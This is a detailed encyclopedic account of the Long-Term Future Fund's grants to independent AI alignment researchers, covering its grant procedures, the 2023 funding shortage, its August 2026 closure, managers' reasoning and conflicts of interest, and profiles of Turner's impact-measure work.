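# Independent alignment researchers funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, 2018 to 2026

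## How the fund worked, from 2017 to its closure in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, especially those that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. It was part of EA Funds, a platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched in 2017 so that donors could pool their money and let people who knew the field choose the recipients. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. The managers closed the fund in August 2026. According to EA Funds, it had by then made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 each.

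Many of those grants went to individuals. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and the people who do it usually work for an AI company, a university or a nonprofit institute. An independent alignment researcher has no such employer and lives on a grant. Some recipients are harder to classify. Alex Turner was a doctoral student when the fund first paid him so that he could spend terms on research instead of teaching. Orpheus Lummis got $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a doctorate. People in the field call this an upskilling grant.

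The fund published its grants in payout reports, often with a manager's written reasons. It always funded work outside alignment too. The recipients listed in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) include a doctoral student modelling viral pandemics, a project to make DNA sequencing data easier to analyse, a summer programme on rationality and a researcher in AI forecasting.

The fund's money came from individual donors, many of them in the effective altruism movement, and from a few large donors. The investor Jaan Tallinn gave $675,000 in 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, supplied 40% of the fund's money in 2022, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, an appeal by Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023) for the LTFF and a sister fund.

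### From application to grant

The fund managers, who judged the applications, mostly had other jobs and spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. That figure comes from Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), which she wrote as she stepped down after two years as chair. Parikh was then the only full-time employee of EA Funds.

By 2023 each application went to one manager, the "principal investigator", who weighed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the managers approved the grant if the average cleared a threshold. Zhang and Parikh described this procedure in the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). They warned against reading much into the scores, because managers were mainly judging whether an application would reach the threshold and took less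 care over projects that were plainly above or below it. The average was also often based on few scores. Bergal wrote that for most applications only one manager looked closely, and she gave a second opinion as chair.

CEA had to run its own checks before paying any grant the managers approved, so the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) first posted its April 2019 grants as recommendations. Two recommendations from that round never became grants. One was $20,000 to Lauren Lee for work on burnout, which CEA found did not meet the legal requirements for paying individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the following round, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor paid Lee instead. The other was $28,000 to give copies of a novel to winners of mathematics olympiads, which a private donor funded before CEA had decided.

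Managers often knew the people they were judging. In 2019 Alex Zhu wrote the case for a $30,000 grant to Anand Srinivasan, with whom he had founded a software company. Zhu disclosed the connection in his write-up but did not say whether he had sat out the vote. A former manager, replying to Bergal in 2023, thought that managers relied on their own networks because they had little time and a fair amount of power, and that applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money as a result. The former manager added that a new organisation with a large budget takes far longer to assess than a person does, which led the fund to favour individuals. On this account, the fund supported solo researchers partly because its managers were short of time.

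### From established organisations to named individuals

Nick Beckstead, who was also a program officer at Open Philanthropy, managed the fund alone for its first year and a half. He made the first grant in March 2017, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new nonprofit offering practical support to researchers. Its founder, Andrew Critch, had asked for $50,000. Beckstead gave him all the money the fund held, $14,838, and found the rest elsewhere. His brief explanation in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) was that the idea made sense to him, and that he knew Critch and believed he could carry it out.

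The fund then paid out nothing for more than a year, and by July 2018 it held over $1 million in donations. In *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, Evan Gaensbauer (2018) urged people to stop giving until the fund's management was fixed. He pointed out that donors were told on the fund's web page to expect grants to newer organisations, but Beckstead had said that spring that he would mostly support organisations he already knew.

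Beckstead had also said that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two, because he lacked the time to vet them. He worried less about wasting money than about the harm that badly vetted projects might do, by representing important ideas poorly, or by failing and then staying around and getting in the way of better projects. This is the earliest position that anyone running the fund took on paying people to work alone.

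EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists the grants from Beckstead's last round: $488,994 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing theoretical alignment research, $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), $162,537 to CEA itself and $91,450 to the careers service 80,000 Hours. Beckstead thought these organisations were much less short of money than before. He suggested they spend the grants on saving staff time, for instance on better electronics or childcare.

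Later in 2018 a team replaced him, with Matt Fallshaw as chair and Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* gave reasons that addressed the complaints fairly directly. A team could spend more time on vetting and write fuller explanations, and its members together would know more people in the field than one man did. The team would make grants three times a year, in November, February and June.

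EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) records the team's first round, which included the first grants to named individuals. Jan Kulveit received $21,000 for a summer school on AI safety, Ozzie Gooen received $20,000 for an online forecasting community, and Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco received about $4,500 for an informal conference. The remaining $50,000 went to MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit testing alignment ideas in applications. None of the grants paid anyone to do alignment research independently. More than 50 small projects had applied, and the managers would have liked to give them about $250,000 in total, more than twice what the round paid out.

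The next round was much larger. After applications had been open for a month, the fund unexpectedly received a donation of about $715,000, and the managers reopened applications for two more weeks. They voted independently, reached a consensus through discussion and gave $875,150 to the 21 recipients listed in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). CFAR, MIRI and Ought received a total of $250,000. The other 18 grants were listed under individuals' names, though some of these people ran projects: a forecasting platform, a biosecurity summit, a community hub and Robert Miles's videos on alignment.

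The fund first paid people to do alignment research on their own in this round. Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo each received $30,000 for what Zhu called independent deconfusion research, meaning work to clear up the field's basic concepts. Turner received the same amount. The four grants make up about a seventh of the round. The surprise donation equaled four-fifths of everything the managers gave away that spring, so they probably would not have taken so many such risks without it.

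The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, called the fund of this period "a different, more active beast" than Beckstead's. Its managers were still short of time, which Oliver Habryka (2019) gave as the reason that a November round of $466,000 to 15 recipients lacked a full set of write-ups.

### Rolling applications and fewer published reasons

Bergal joined in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021. She pushed hardest to replace the three fixed rounds with rolling applications, which let anyone apply at any time. She credited the idea to Gooen, one of the fund's first individual grantees. Under fixed rounds, a person who had just left a job or finished a course might wait months for the next deadline. She believed rolling applications brought in good projects that no other funder would have seen. The figures in her reflections show that the fund's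 workload grew greatly. The rates and averages are calculated from her totals.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share accepted | 16% | 30% |
| Total | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $34,600 |

Applications roughly quadrupled while grants rose nearly eightfold, so an applicant's chances almost doubled. The typical grant size hardly changed. The 30% figure covers applications from both before and after November 2022, when the managers raised their funding threshold.

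The fund's public reporting declined. In 2021 the managers made public reporting optional for grantees, which Bergal thought attracted better applicants. She also stopped requiring detailed payout reports, because evaluation alone was overwhelming the managers, and relied on a database of grants instead. She had hoped that managers would keep publishing their reasons voluntarily, but conceded that this was never going to happen without her active encouragement. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money went to grants that the fund did not report publicly at all. Bergal described a trade-off between contributing to common knowledge and making more good grants, and she preferred to make the grants.

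That preference makes the managers' thinking harder to judge. They published their fullest reasons for grants made when the fund was small, but the fund made nearly a third of all its grants in the year to March 2023.

### The shortage of 2023

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of grants for the same kinds of work, shut down. Its money, and the promise of more, had drawn people into AI safety. Many of them now needed another funder, and the LTFF received more applications. Each decision became harder and mattered more because there was less money elsewhere, Bergal wrote, and the aftermath of the collapse took up at least one manager's time. Meanwhile, donations were falling, which Zhang and Parikh attributed partly to FTX and partly to a poor year for technology shares and cryptocurrency.

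The LTFF then became more independent of Open Philanthropy, its largest backer. Bergal worked there while she chaired the fund, and her supervisor, Claire Zabel, also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. In August 2023 EA Funds announced that Bergal would step down as chair and that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a matching offer. For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each of two funds. Both sides wanted small projects to depend less on a single funder and to feel freer to disagree with it. Zabel cautioned donors against taking the match as a strong endorsement.

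Later that month Zhang and Parikh published their appeal. They estimated the LTFF could make good use of $1 million a month, or $6 million over six months, and needed $200,000 for running costs. They expected ordinary donations to bring in about $700,000, which the match would increase to $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. Another $2 million from donors would close the gap, because Open Philanthropy would still add $2.1 million before reaching its matching limit.

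By 13 September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which the match raised to $3.3 million. That allowed the fund to spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half of what the managers wanted. Donors had used up the matching offer by 21 December.

In the meantime the managers turned people away by raising the average score required for funding, from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in the summer of 2023. To show donors the effect, Zhang and Parikh wrote fictional applications that blended real ones and sorted them by the budget at which each would get funded. Independent research appears at every budget level. A highly recommended graduate with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, asking for $55,000 to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail, would get the money even if the fund had only $100,000 for six months. A computer scientist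 who had already received an upskilling grant "without substantial results", and now wanted $85,000 for a year of research into agent foundations (the mathematics of goals, beliefs and decisions in any agent), would get it only if the budget reached $7.5 million.

Zhang also described the borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted six to twelve months' pay for a project that a mentor liked and the managers did not. The applicant showed some signs of ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have narrowly won funding before November 2022 and fallen slightly short afterwards.

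Stronger applicants were held up too. Participants in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, were applying for money to continue work they had begun there. Habryka rated these applications above the usual standard and said that a lack of money was preventing good grants. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the batch he had read.

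Applicants also waited a median of 29 days for a reply between January 2022 and April 2023. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited very long. Bergal accepted much of the blame and changed the application form to warn applicants that the fund was low on capacity and might miss their deadline, and to advise anyone in a hurry to apply elsewhere too.

People came to disagree about how much a lack of money limited the field. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023), John Wentworth argued that the situation had reversed within a month or two. Grantmakers had told him for years that they had more money than promising people to fund, and now they had more promising people than money. Wentworth, who was living on an LTFF grant himself, admitted that his evidence was mostly word of mouth. He urged people with money to give it now,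 and thought that taking a well-paid job in order to donate might again be useful if the shortage lasted. He added that grants for upskilling and recruitment made much less sense to grantmakers than before, and that applicants who asked for less might do better.

Several readers agreed. One had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they lacked qualified people to hand out money fast enough. Another found that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had made 53 AI safety grants, with a median of $239,000, while the LTFF had made 135, with a median of $19,000. He reasoned that if a small grant takes about as much work to assess as a large one, evaluators may run out of time before they run out of money. A third replied that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for funding, as funders do when money is the limit. Under the copy of Wentworth's post on the EA Forum, a sceptic noted that the LTFF appeared to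 have $2 million in the bank. A manager answered that the true figure was $1.8 million, that the fund had already promised some of it, and that monthly grants exceeded monthly donations.

Both diagnoses apply to the LTFF. It replied slowly because it had too few evaluators. But its managers raised the bar the second time because they feared running out of cash, so for applicants near the bar, the outcome depended on money. Independent research was still near the bar after the worst period had passed. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, published by the LTFF in November 2024, begins its examples of narrowly accepted or refused applications with a six-month stipend for someone continuing independent work on AI safety.

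### Closure in August 2026

The fund still had about $3.7 million when it explained its closure, so lack of money was not the reason. Parikh, by then its head, gave several reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), and said that other managers might not share them all. Few others had made grants in AI safety in 2017, but by 2026 other funders ran large programmes, including grants for people changing career. Bergal had written three years earlier that she would welcome such an outcome. The managers also had other work that they thought more valuable. Parikh doubted that the field's greatest need was more hours of grant evaluation. He thought full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work to develop the deep understanding needed to back a good idea that nobody else rates.

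His remaining reason was that the grants he had been most excited about often created the most legal risk for CEA. His first example was grants to individuals. Such grants took disproportionate time, and he had found himself choosing which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

About $2.8 million of the balance was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects (those concerned with humanity's distant future). Much of it would pass through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The platform was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first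 round. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader replied that personal ties were a bigger worry than fees, because the field was so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

The other $0.9 million or so helped start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, under a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Parikh did not want to hand over the old name because he thought the LTFF's record reflected the judgement of particular people. The new fund takes applications from individuals at any time, expects most grants to be under $150,000, and promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

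Its founders have a different view of what is scarce. EA Funds expects a great deal of new philanthropic money from people who have grown rich on AI, citing an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes, and argues that the field has too few organisations able to absorb it. EA Funds made this forecast while asking for donations. The announcement also lists upskilling grants, the LTFF's speciality, alongside fellowships and courses as things the field already has plenty of.

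## Reasons the fund managers gave for and against paying people to work alone

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka admitted that he could think of projects he would rather fund than the ones he was approving. He could only choose among the people who applied, and he had little time to improve their plans. He often backed a project because it was one of very few of a kind he thought important. Under these limits, managers who wanted to pay someone to work alone had to rely on something other than a perfect plan, and they disagreed about what that should be.

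### Backing a person's judgement

Habryka put most weight on judgement. David Manheim, who had a doctorate in public policy from the RAND Corporation, asked in August 2019 for $30,000 to spend two or three months modelling how governments and companies might behave as AI systems grew stronger. Habryka was not excited by the project. He expected academic research on international relations to be worse than research in most sciences, because politics influences it and its scholars can run few experiments. He conceded that he had read little of it.

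Habryka approved the grant because he trusted Manheim to notice important ideas and act on them. Manheim had seen a terse post by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it) and had written a paper on the subject with him. Manheim also had a strong record in forecasting, and people he had mentored spoke well of him. Habryka told him to work on whatever he thought best, and said he would much rather Manheim be free to do that than have to do unrelated work such as university teaching.

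This freedom depended on Manheim's habit of arguing his ideas in public, where other people could use them. Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant without it, and he would have hesitated to fund Manheim again if the public writing stopped. He repeated the reasoning in EA Funds' May 2021 report, when Manheim received $80,000 for a group of researchers mapping the uncertainties behind arguments about AI risk. Habryka found the plan vague and worried about giving so large a team so little focus, but he was willing to pay for it because his best guess was that some promising people would get time to think about AI risk fairly freely.

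Habryka made a related argument for Tegan McCaslin's first grant, $30,000 in April 2019. She had just left AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, and wanted to research AI forecasting and strategy while she looked for senior researchers to work with. In the EA Funds report, he wrote that helping someone the field already trusts find a better place is easier than finding and vetting a stranger. He added that salaries in the field were low, so a person whose job ended had few savings and had to look for income just when she needed time to think about what to do next.

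Habryka had read a little of McCaslin's research and liked it, but said this was not why he recommended the grant. If she applied again after six months to continue alone, he would want to read much more of her work and ask how she chose her questions. So the grant paid for a job search as much as for research. His first reason, that he had known her for years, also necessarily favours insiders over strangers.

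Habryka judged ideas himself when he felt able to. In July 2021 he recommended $80,000 for Alex Flint, who had worked independently for about a year on the hidden assumptions in how researchers frame alignment problems. In his reasons, which Bergal and colleagues published, he ranked Flint's work among the best that independent researchers had produced. He feared that without such work people would leave the hard problems for easier ones that bring prestige sooner. He thought Flint sometimes lost something important when he simplified a problem, but found even that useful because it showed where the important part was. He doubted Alex Turner's research direction, however, and relied on the judgment of other researchers who liked it.

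### Trusting one's own sense of the ideas

The fund managers took an "inside view" when they judged a project by their own understanding of its content, and an "outside view" when they relied on references, track records and comparable cases. Alex Zhu relied heavily on the inside view in April 2019, when he recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo.

Kunapuli wanted to use biology to study two problems in AI safety. One is safe exploration, or how a system can try unfamiliar actions as it learns without doing serious damage. The other is robustness to distributional shift, or how a system can keep working when conditions differ from those in training. He pointed out in his application that most mutations kill neither the organism nor the ecosystem around it, although one would expect such complicated systems to be fragile. He hoped to learn why. Zhu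 did not discuss an obvious weakness in the analogy, which is that natural selection involves a great many deaths. Kunapuli had spent a summer at the New England Complex Systems Institute and six months running an AI hardware company he had co-founded.

Srinivasan wanted a way to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally, based on its architecture and training. Zhu's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which represents board positions and future moves but cannot represent a plan to seize power. Developers already make such judgements by intuition, but Zhu worried that powerful systems would find solutions nobody expected, and that developers under competitive pressure would be tempted to convince themselves their systems were safe. A proof about a general-purpose system would have to rule out far more than a proof about AlphaGo, which handles only Go.

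Girardo's proposal was the most abstract, and Zhu described it in one sentence. Girardo was looking for the basic elements from which to build representations of hierarchical abstractions, and drew on type theory, category theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience.

Zhu gave almost the same reason for all three grants, which was that the research directions were promising and he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked with the applicant. Nobody else can check what he learned from those conversations. For Girardo, he also cited a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher. As a safeguard, Zhu said that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of each man's work, but he set no date or standard for the assessment. MIRI also received $50,000 in the same round, so its researchers would be judging the choices of one of its donors.

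In August 2019 Zhu had more outside evidence before he decided on two grants, though most of it still came from one organisation, MIRI. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked for $30,000, enough for about a year and a half, to study self-reference with tools from type theory and category theory. MIRI had already offered him an internship, and he was to report to its researchers regularly afterwards. Alexander Siegenfeld, a doctoral student in physics at MIT, received $20,000 to look for better ways to describe complex systems at several scales at once. Benson-Tilsen recommended him too.

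### "A sort of tenure"

Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher who joined as a guest manager for the May 2021 round, considered applicants' past work. He wanted researchers with a good record to have "a sort of tenure", so they could pursue whatever excited them even if the fund's managers found it unconvincing. He made this argument about John Wentworth, though he also liked Wentworth's project. The argument mattered more for Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, because Hubinger doubted his project.

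Cohen and colleagues had described an AI agent that acts cautiously because it is pessimistic about what it does not know. David Reber asked for $3,273 to work with Cohen on a practical demonstration. Hubinger suspected that the agent's theoretical guarantees would fail in deep learning, because developers cannot fully control what kind of agent training produces by adjusting the data, the environment or the objective. He still thought the theory helped people understand which designs are possible. Although Reber was the applicant, Hubinger applied the same reasoning because Cohen was keen to work with Reber.

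Reber soon stopped working with Cohen, who chose James Bernardi to take over the project. Hubinger recommended $28,320 for Bernardi in July 2021. He noted Bernardi's background in machine learning engineering but otherwise deferred to Cohen's choice of colleague. The fund had now relied on Cohen's record for two grants to other people, the second nearly nine times as large as the first.

Reber applied again later that year, when he was a doctoral student at Columbia. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues list $20,000 to help him free up time and read about AI safety. Hubinger refused to pay for Reber to give up teaching as well, partly because he was unsure about Reber's own work at that stage. Cohen's record had helped Reber before, but it was not enough to secure this extra money. In the same report, Habryka recommended $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's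 apprentice. This was a similar bet on a collaborator, since Habryka knew little about Eziz and was mainly glad that someone would be working with Wentworth.

Unlike university tenure, Hubinger's version requires the holder to keep applying, and the managers can change their minds each time. It also offers nothing to people at the start of their careers unless someone with a track record takes them on.

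### Doubts about working in isolation

Adam Gleave, who joined as a manager in the same period, set a fairly high bar for long independent projects because he thought it was hard to be a productive researcher in isolation. He said this in May 2021 when he recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi, who had finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing and wanted a year to move into alignment. Shimi planned to summarise other people's research and to find a precise definition of goal-directedness, the property of behaving as if pursuing a goal. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but he thought trying would expose researchers' unstated assumptions.

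Shimi met the standard for a grant for three reasons. His doctorate had given him research experience, so he needed less oversight. Hubinger mentored him for about an hour a week, which provided accountability and a second opinion. He also wanted a job at an organisation but had struggled to find one during the pandemic, and the grant would support him while he searched. Gleave mainly worried that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations. Gleave did not know their field well enough to judge them, so he relied on Shimi's recent writing about AI instead.

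Elsewhere in the May 2021 report, while assessing a different grant, Gleave wrote that he would be very happy to pay $50 for an extra hour from a typical junior AI safety researcher, would narrowly favour paying $100 and would lean against $200. These were rough figures, which he could adjust by a factor of four in either direction depending on the person. Shimi's grant comes to about $30 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year. If Shimi got as much done alone as a typical junior researcher, that was a good price by Gleave's figures, so Gleave's high bar seems to come from doubts about how much people get done alone rather than from the cost.

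Gleave applied a lower standard to Joe Collman, who received $35,000 in July 2021 after two earlier grants. Collman was studying ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human reach the right answer. He had found a new problem with debate and proposed a new version of it, but Gleave could not fully assess the proposal because Collman had not yet written it up in detail. Gleave would normally have wanted to see finished projects after several years of funding, but he gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because ambitious research can take a long time to show results. He warned that concrete output would count for more if Collman applied again.

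Daniel Eth, a guest manager, made the fullest case for caution in a May 2021 report that recommended giving McCaslin more money. She had received a second grant of $40,000 in November 2019, which the Long-Term Future Fund listed as support for independent research. The new grant of $80,401 brought her total to $150,401 over two years. Habryka had first intended the money to help her find a role, but it had become her regular income.

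Eth had read a report by McCaslin comparing bird and primate brains, and had skimmed her draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning as ways of producing intelligence. He thought she had picked important questions that academics would dismiss as too speculative, and handled the uncertainty well. He saw a shortage of data as her main weakness, and suspected she could find more if she looked.

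Eth then set out three dangers of doing research alone for a long time. The most serious was drifting away from what the field needs to know and producing work of negligible value, though he saw no sign of this in McCaslin's case. Independent researchers also get little feedback on their projects and skills. Finally, their good work may find few readers because no organisation circulates it. Eth thought McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved. He advised her to publish unfinished work more widely, for instance on the EA Forum, to get more feedback and readers.

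Habryka shared the concern about feedback for beginners. When he assessed AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers work in teams on research projects, he criticised its lack of mentorship and called feedback on research directions one of the most important things for people new to the field. He had nevertheless been willing to pay a beginner to study largely alone.

### Small grants to little-known people

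That beginner was Orpheus Lummis, who received $10,000 in April 2019. Lummis planned to work through textbooks, rebuild well-known algorithms from scratch and join an AI safety reading group in Montreal. Habryka was less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended that round. He had heard good things about Lummis but had not followed them up, and he would have arranged a conversation given slightly more time. He accepted less vetting because the grant was the smallest in the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm. He also believed that time to study and reflect is especially valuable for people on an academic path, who might otherwise go straight into making AI more capable.

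Marc-Everin Carauleanu received $2,491 in May 2021 to write about how altruism evolved in humans and what this might teach alignment researchers. None of the managers knew much about him, and he had little record in AI safety, but Hubinger liked the project a great deal. He argued that evolution is the only known process that has produced human-level intelligence, and that understanding how it produced concern for others could help people design systems that have to get along with one another. He took the choice of topic as evidence of good research taste, and a conversation with Carauleanu reassured him further.

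Hubinger said the small sum lowered the standard for funding only slightly, because he did not think AI safety was short of money. Both men could try something for a few months at little cost to the fund, which made a lack of evidence easier to accept. This reasoning does not apply to grants like McCaslin's third, where a mistake would have wasted $80,000 and perhaps another year or more of a researcher's career.

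### Who could check the managers' choices

In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a 2019 EA Forum discussion, one commenter said that most of the people funded for independent AI safety research in April and August had little or no online presence. Turner and Manheim were the only exceptions the commenter knew of. The commenter would rather have funded people who wrote interesting things about AI safety on the online forum LessWrong, and named five, including Wentworth and Hubinger. The fund later gave Wentworth several grants and made Hubinger a manager.

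A manager replied that few people with a history of writing online had applied, and that Zhu had found some of the grantees by networking. One of the five people named had applied once, with little effort, and the managers had rejected the application. This person was sceptical of anyone who took research money and published nothing, because a field cannot progress if its members keep their ideas in private notes. Another commenter countered that most alignment researchers post little, and that people who attend private research retreats are on average better than people who post. Outsiders cannot confirm whether this is true.

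In the same discussion, Habryka explained how the managers handled conflicts of interest. If a manager had a personal or professional tie to an applicant, that manager or a colleague who noticed it recorded it in the voting spreadsheet. The others then decided whether the manager should withdraw, and so far they had always agreed with the manager's own assessment. Any manager could veto a grant. The managers had no precise definition of a conflict, and CEA was drafting stricter rules that mainly covered grants to managers' own organisations.

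Habryka said the managers disclosed a conflict of interest in the published reasons when the conflicted manager's vote had affected the outcome. Zhu disclosed that he had founded a company with Srinivasan, which suggests that his vote affected the outcome. Zhu disclosed personal ties in three of his four write-ups in August 2019. Siegenfeld was a friend from university, and the head of Roam Research, a software company, was a friend and former housemate. Stag Lynn, who received $23,000 to build up his technical skills, was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him when the managers made the grant. Habryka added his own favourable assessment of Lynn as a more neutral opinion.

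By May 2021 the managers were publishing recusal notes. Hubinger did not vote on Shimi's grant because he mentored him, and Eth did not vote on Manheim's because the two were leading the project together. The practice was inconsistent. In December 2021 Hubinger evaluated Shimi's request for another $17,355 and called it "a very robustly good grant", without mentioning the mentoring or his earlier recusal.

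Anonymous grants were harder still to check. In May 2021 the fund made one of $33,000 for research on how AI systems learn from human preferences. Hubinger was only moderately excited by the project, but the applicant would be working with people at an established safety organisation. He said that the managers allowed anonymity only for compelling reasons and that there were no conflicts of interest. He also asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who had no role at the fund, to look at the grant, and Ziegler thought it "pretty solid". This gave donors some assurance without revealing the applicant's name.

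The managers explained later grants to anonymous recipients in much less detail. In December 2021 Bergal wrote one sentence to explain a $90,000 grant to an alignment researcher, saying that the person had a strong track record and would work independently for six months. Hubinger wrote a few lines about a $30,000 grant to a safety researcher whose work he admired and who wanted more time for it. Bergal and colleagues named no outside reviewer for either grant. They also left two grants out of the report at the recipients' request. Until mid-2021 the managers could refer people who could not accept publicity to private donors. Once public reports became optional in July, they could pay such people from the fund, and 11% of its money later went to unreported grants.

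Bergal preferred making more good grants to publishing more of the reasons for them, though she accepted in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that others might disagree. She had no particular reason to think that the quality of grants had declined, but she wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Managers were debating grants less among themselves while explaining fewer of them to the public, which weakens her reassurance about quality.

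The former manager who criticised the fund's reliance on personal networks thought this reliance favoured effective altruists and rationalists (members of a related movement centred on clear reasoning) and made good candidates from elsewhere hard to notice. This manager had left because of other commitments and chose not to return after growing sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. The proposed remedy was to hire managers with more time and less expertise. Bergal, answering another reader, said that evaluators she considered weaker had sometimes wanted to reject excellent applications or missed serious problems, so she then had to read the applications herself.

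Evidence could help resolve some of this disagreement. Habryka and Hubinger paid people whose research directions they doubted, while Zhu chose directions he believed in. Comparing what their grantees produced could help show whether a funder needs to believe in the direction. Gleave and Eth questioned whether people can keep doing good research without an institution, and the careers of those who tried partly test this. It is harder to settle whether outsiders can check the fund's choices, because they can't trace the results of grants it never made public.

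## Three researchers the fund backed: Turner, Wentworth and Kosoy

Alex Turner, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy each received more than one grant, and the managers who recommended the grants had very different opinions of their research. Oliver Habryka doubted that Turner was working on the right problem. Evan Hubinger was excited by Wentworth's research. Habryka could not follow Kosoy's mathematics well enough to judge it himself.

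| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | April 2019 | $30,000 | Doctoral research on limiting what AI systems do |
| Turner | January 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power |
| Turner | May 2021 | $30,000 | Defining the problem of side effects |
| Turner | 2022 | $31,500 | Top-up to a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley |
| Turner and team | March 2023 | $115,411 | Changing a network's motivations from the inside |
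| Turner | April 2023 | $220,000 | A year on shard theory and interpretability |
| Wentworth | November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction |
| Wentworth | May 2021 | $35,000 | Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Wentworth | Late 2021 | $50,000 | Six months of general research, paid by a private funder |
| Wentworth | September 2022 | $180,000 | A year on applications of natural abstraction |
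| Kosoy | November 2020 | $100,000 | The learning-theoretic agenda |
| Kosoy | April 2023 | $100,000 | Half of two years' pay for the same agenda |

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the managers had approved Turner's $220,000 but not yet paid it. The fund's database entry, *Alexander Turner*, dates the award to January 2023.

### Alex Turner

In early 2019 Turner, then in the third year of his doctorate, wanted a term or more away from teaching to work on "impact measurement". This is the search for an equation that measures how much an agent changes its environment, so that designers can limit the change. In his application, part of which EA Funds published, he gave the example of a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible, which would make only a few thousand if its impact were well limited.

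The summer before, he had designed a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent its main task and also a set of other goals, which can be random. For each possible action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue those other goals afterwards, and compares this with how well it could pursue them if it did nothing. It pays a penalty for any difference. In simplified form, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

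R(action) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where R is the reward from the main task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve the i-th other goal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a box in its way, and its one other goal is to put the box by the window. If it does nothing, it can still achieve a value of 0.9 on that goal. If it shoves the box into a corner and cannot pull it out again, that value falls to 0. Shoving the box earns the full task reward of 1, while walking round it takes longer and earns 0.8. With the penalty weight λ at 1, shoving scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and walking round, which has no penalty, scores 0.8. The robot therefore walks round, although nobody told it that boxes matter.

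Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also penalizes the robot for gaining abilities. If the robot took a master key that raised the value of its other goal from 0.5 to 0.9, the penalty would be 0.4. The method has a loophole because the penalty measures only what the agent itself can do. An agent might build a helper to pursue the main task without limit while the agent's own abilities stayed the same.

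Habryka thought that work on impact measures was very unlikely to produce much progress on the central problems of alignment. Several researchers he had spoken to agreed, but others he trusted were enthusiastic. Without their endorsement he would probably have refused the grant or made it smaller, because he feared it would draw attention away from better approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He did endorse the way Turner worked. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked for criticism early, and begun on open problems long before he had finished the usual reading.

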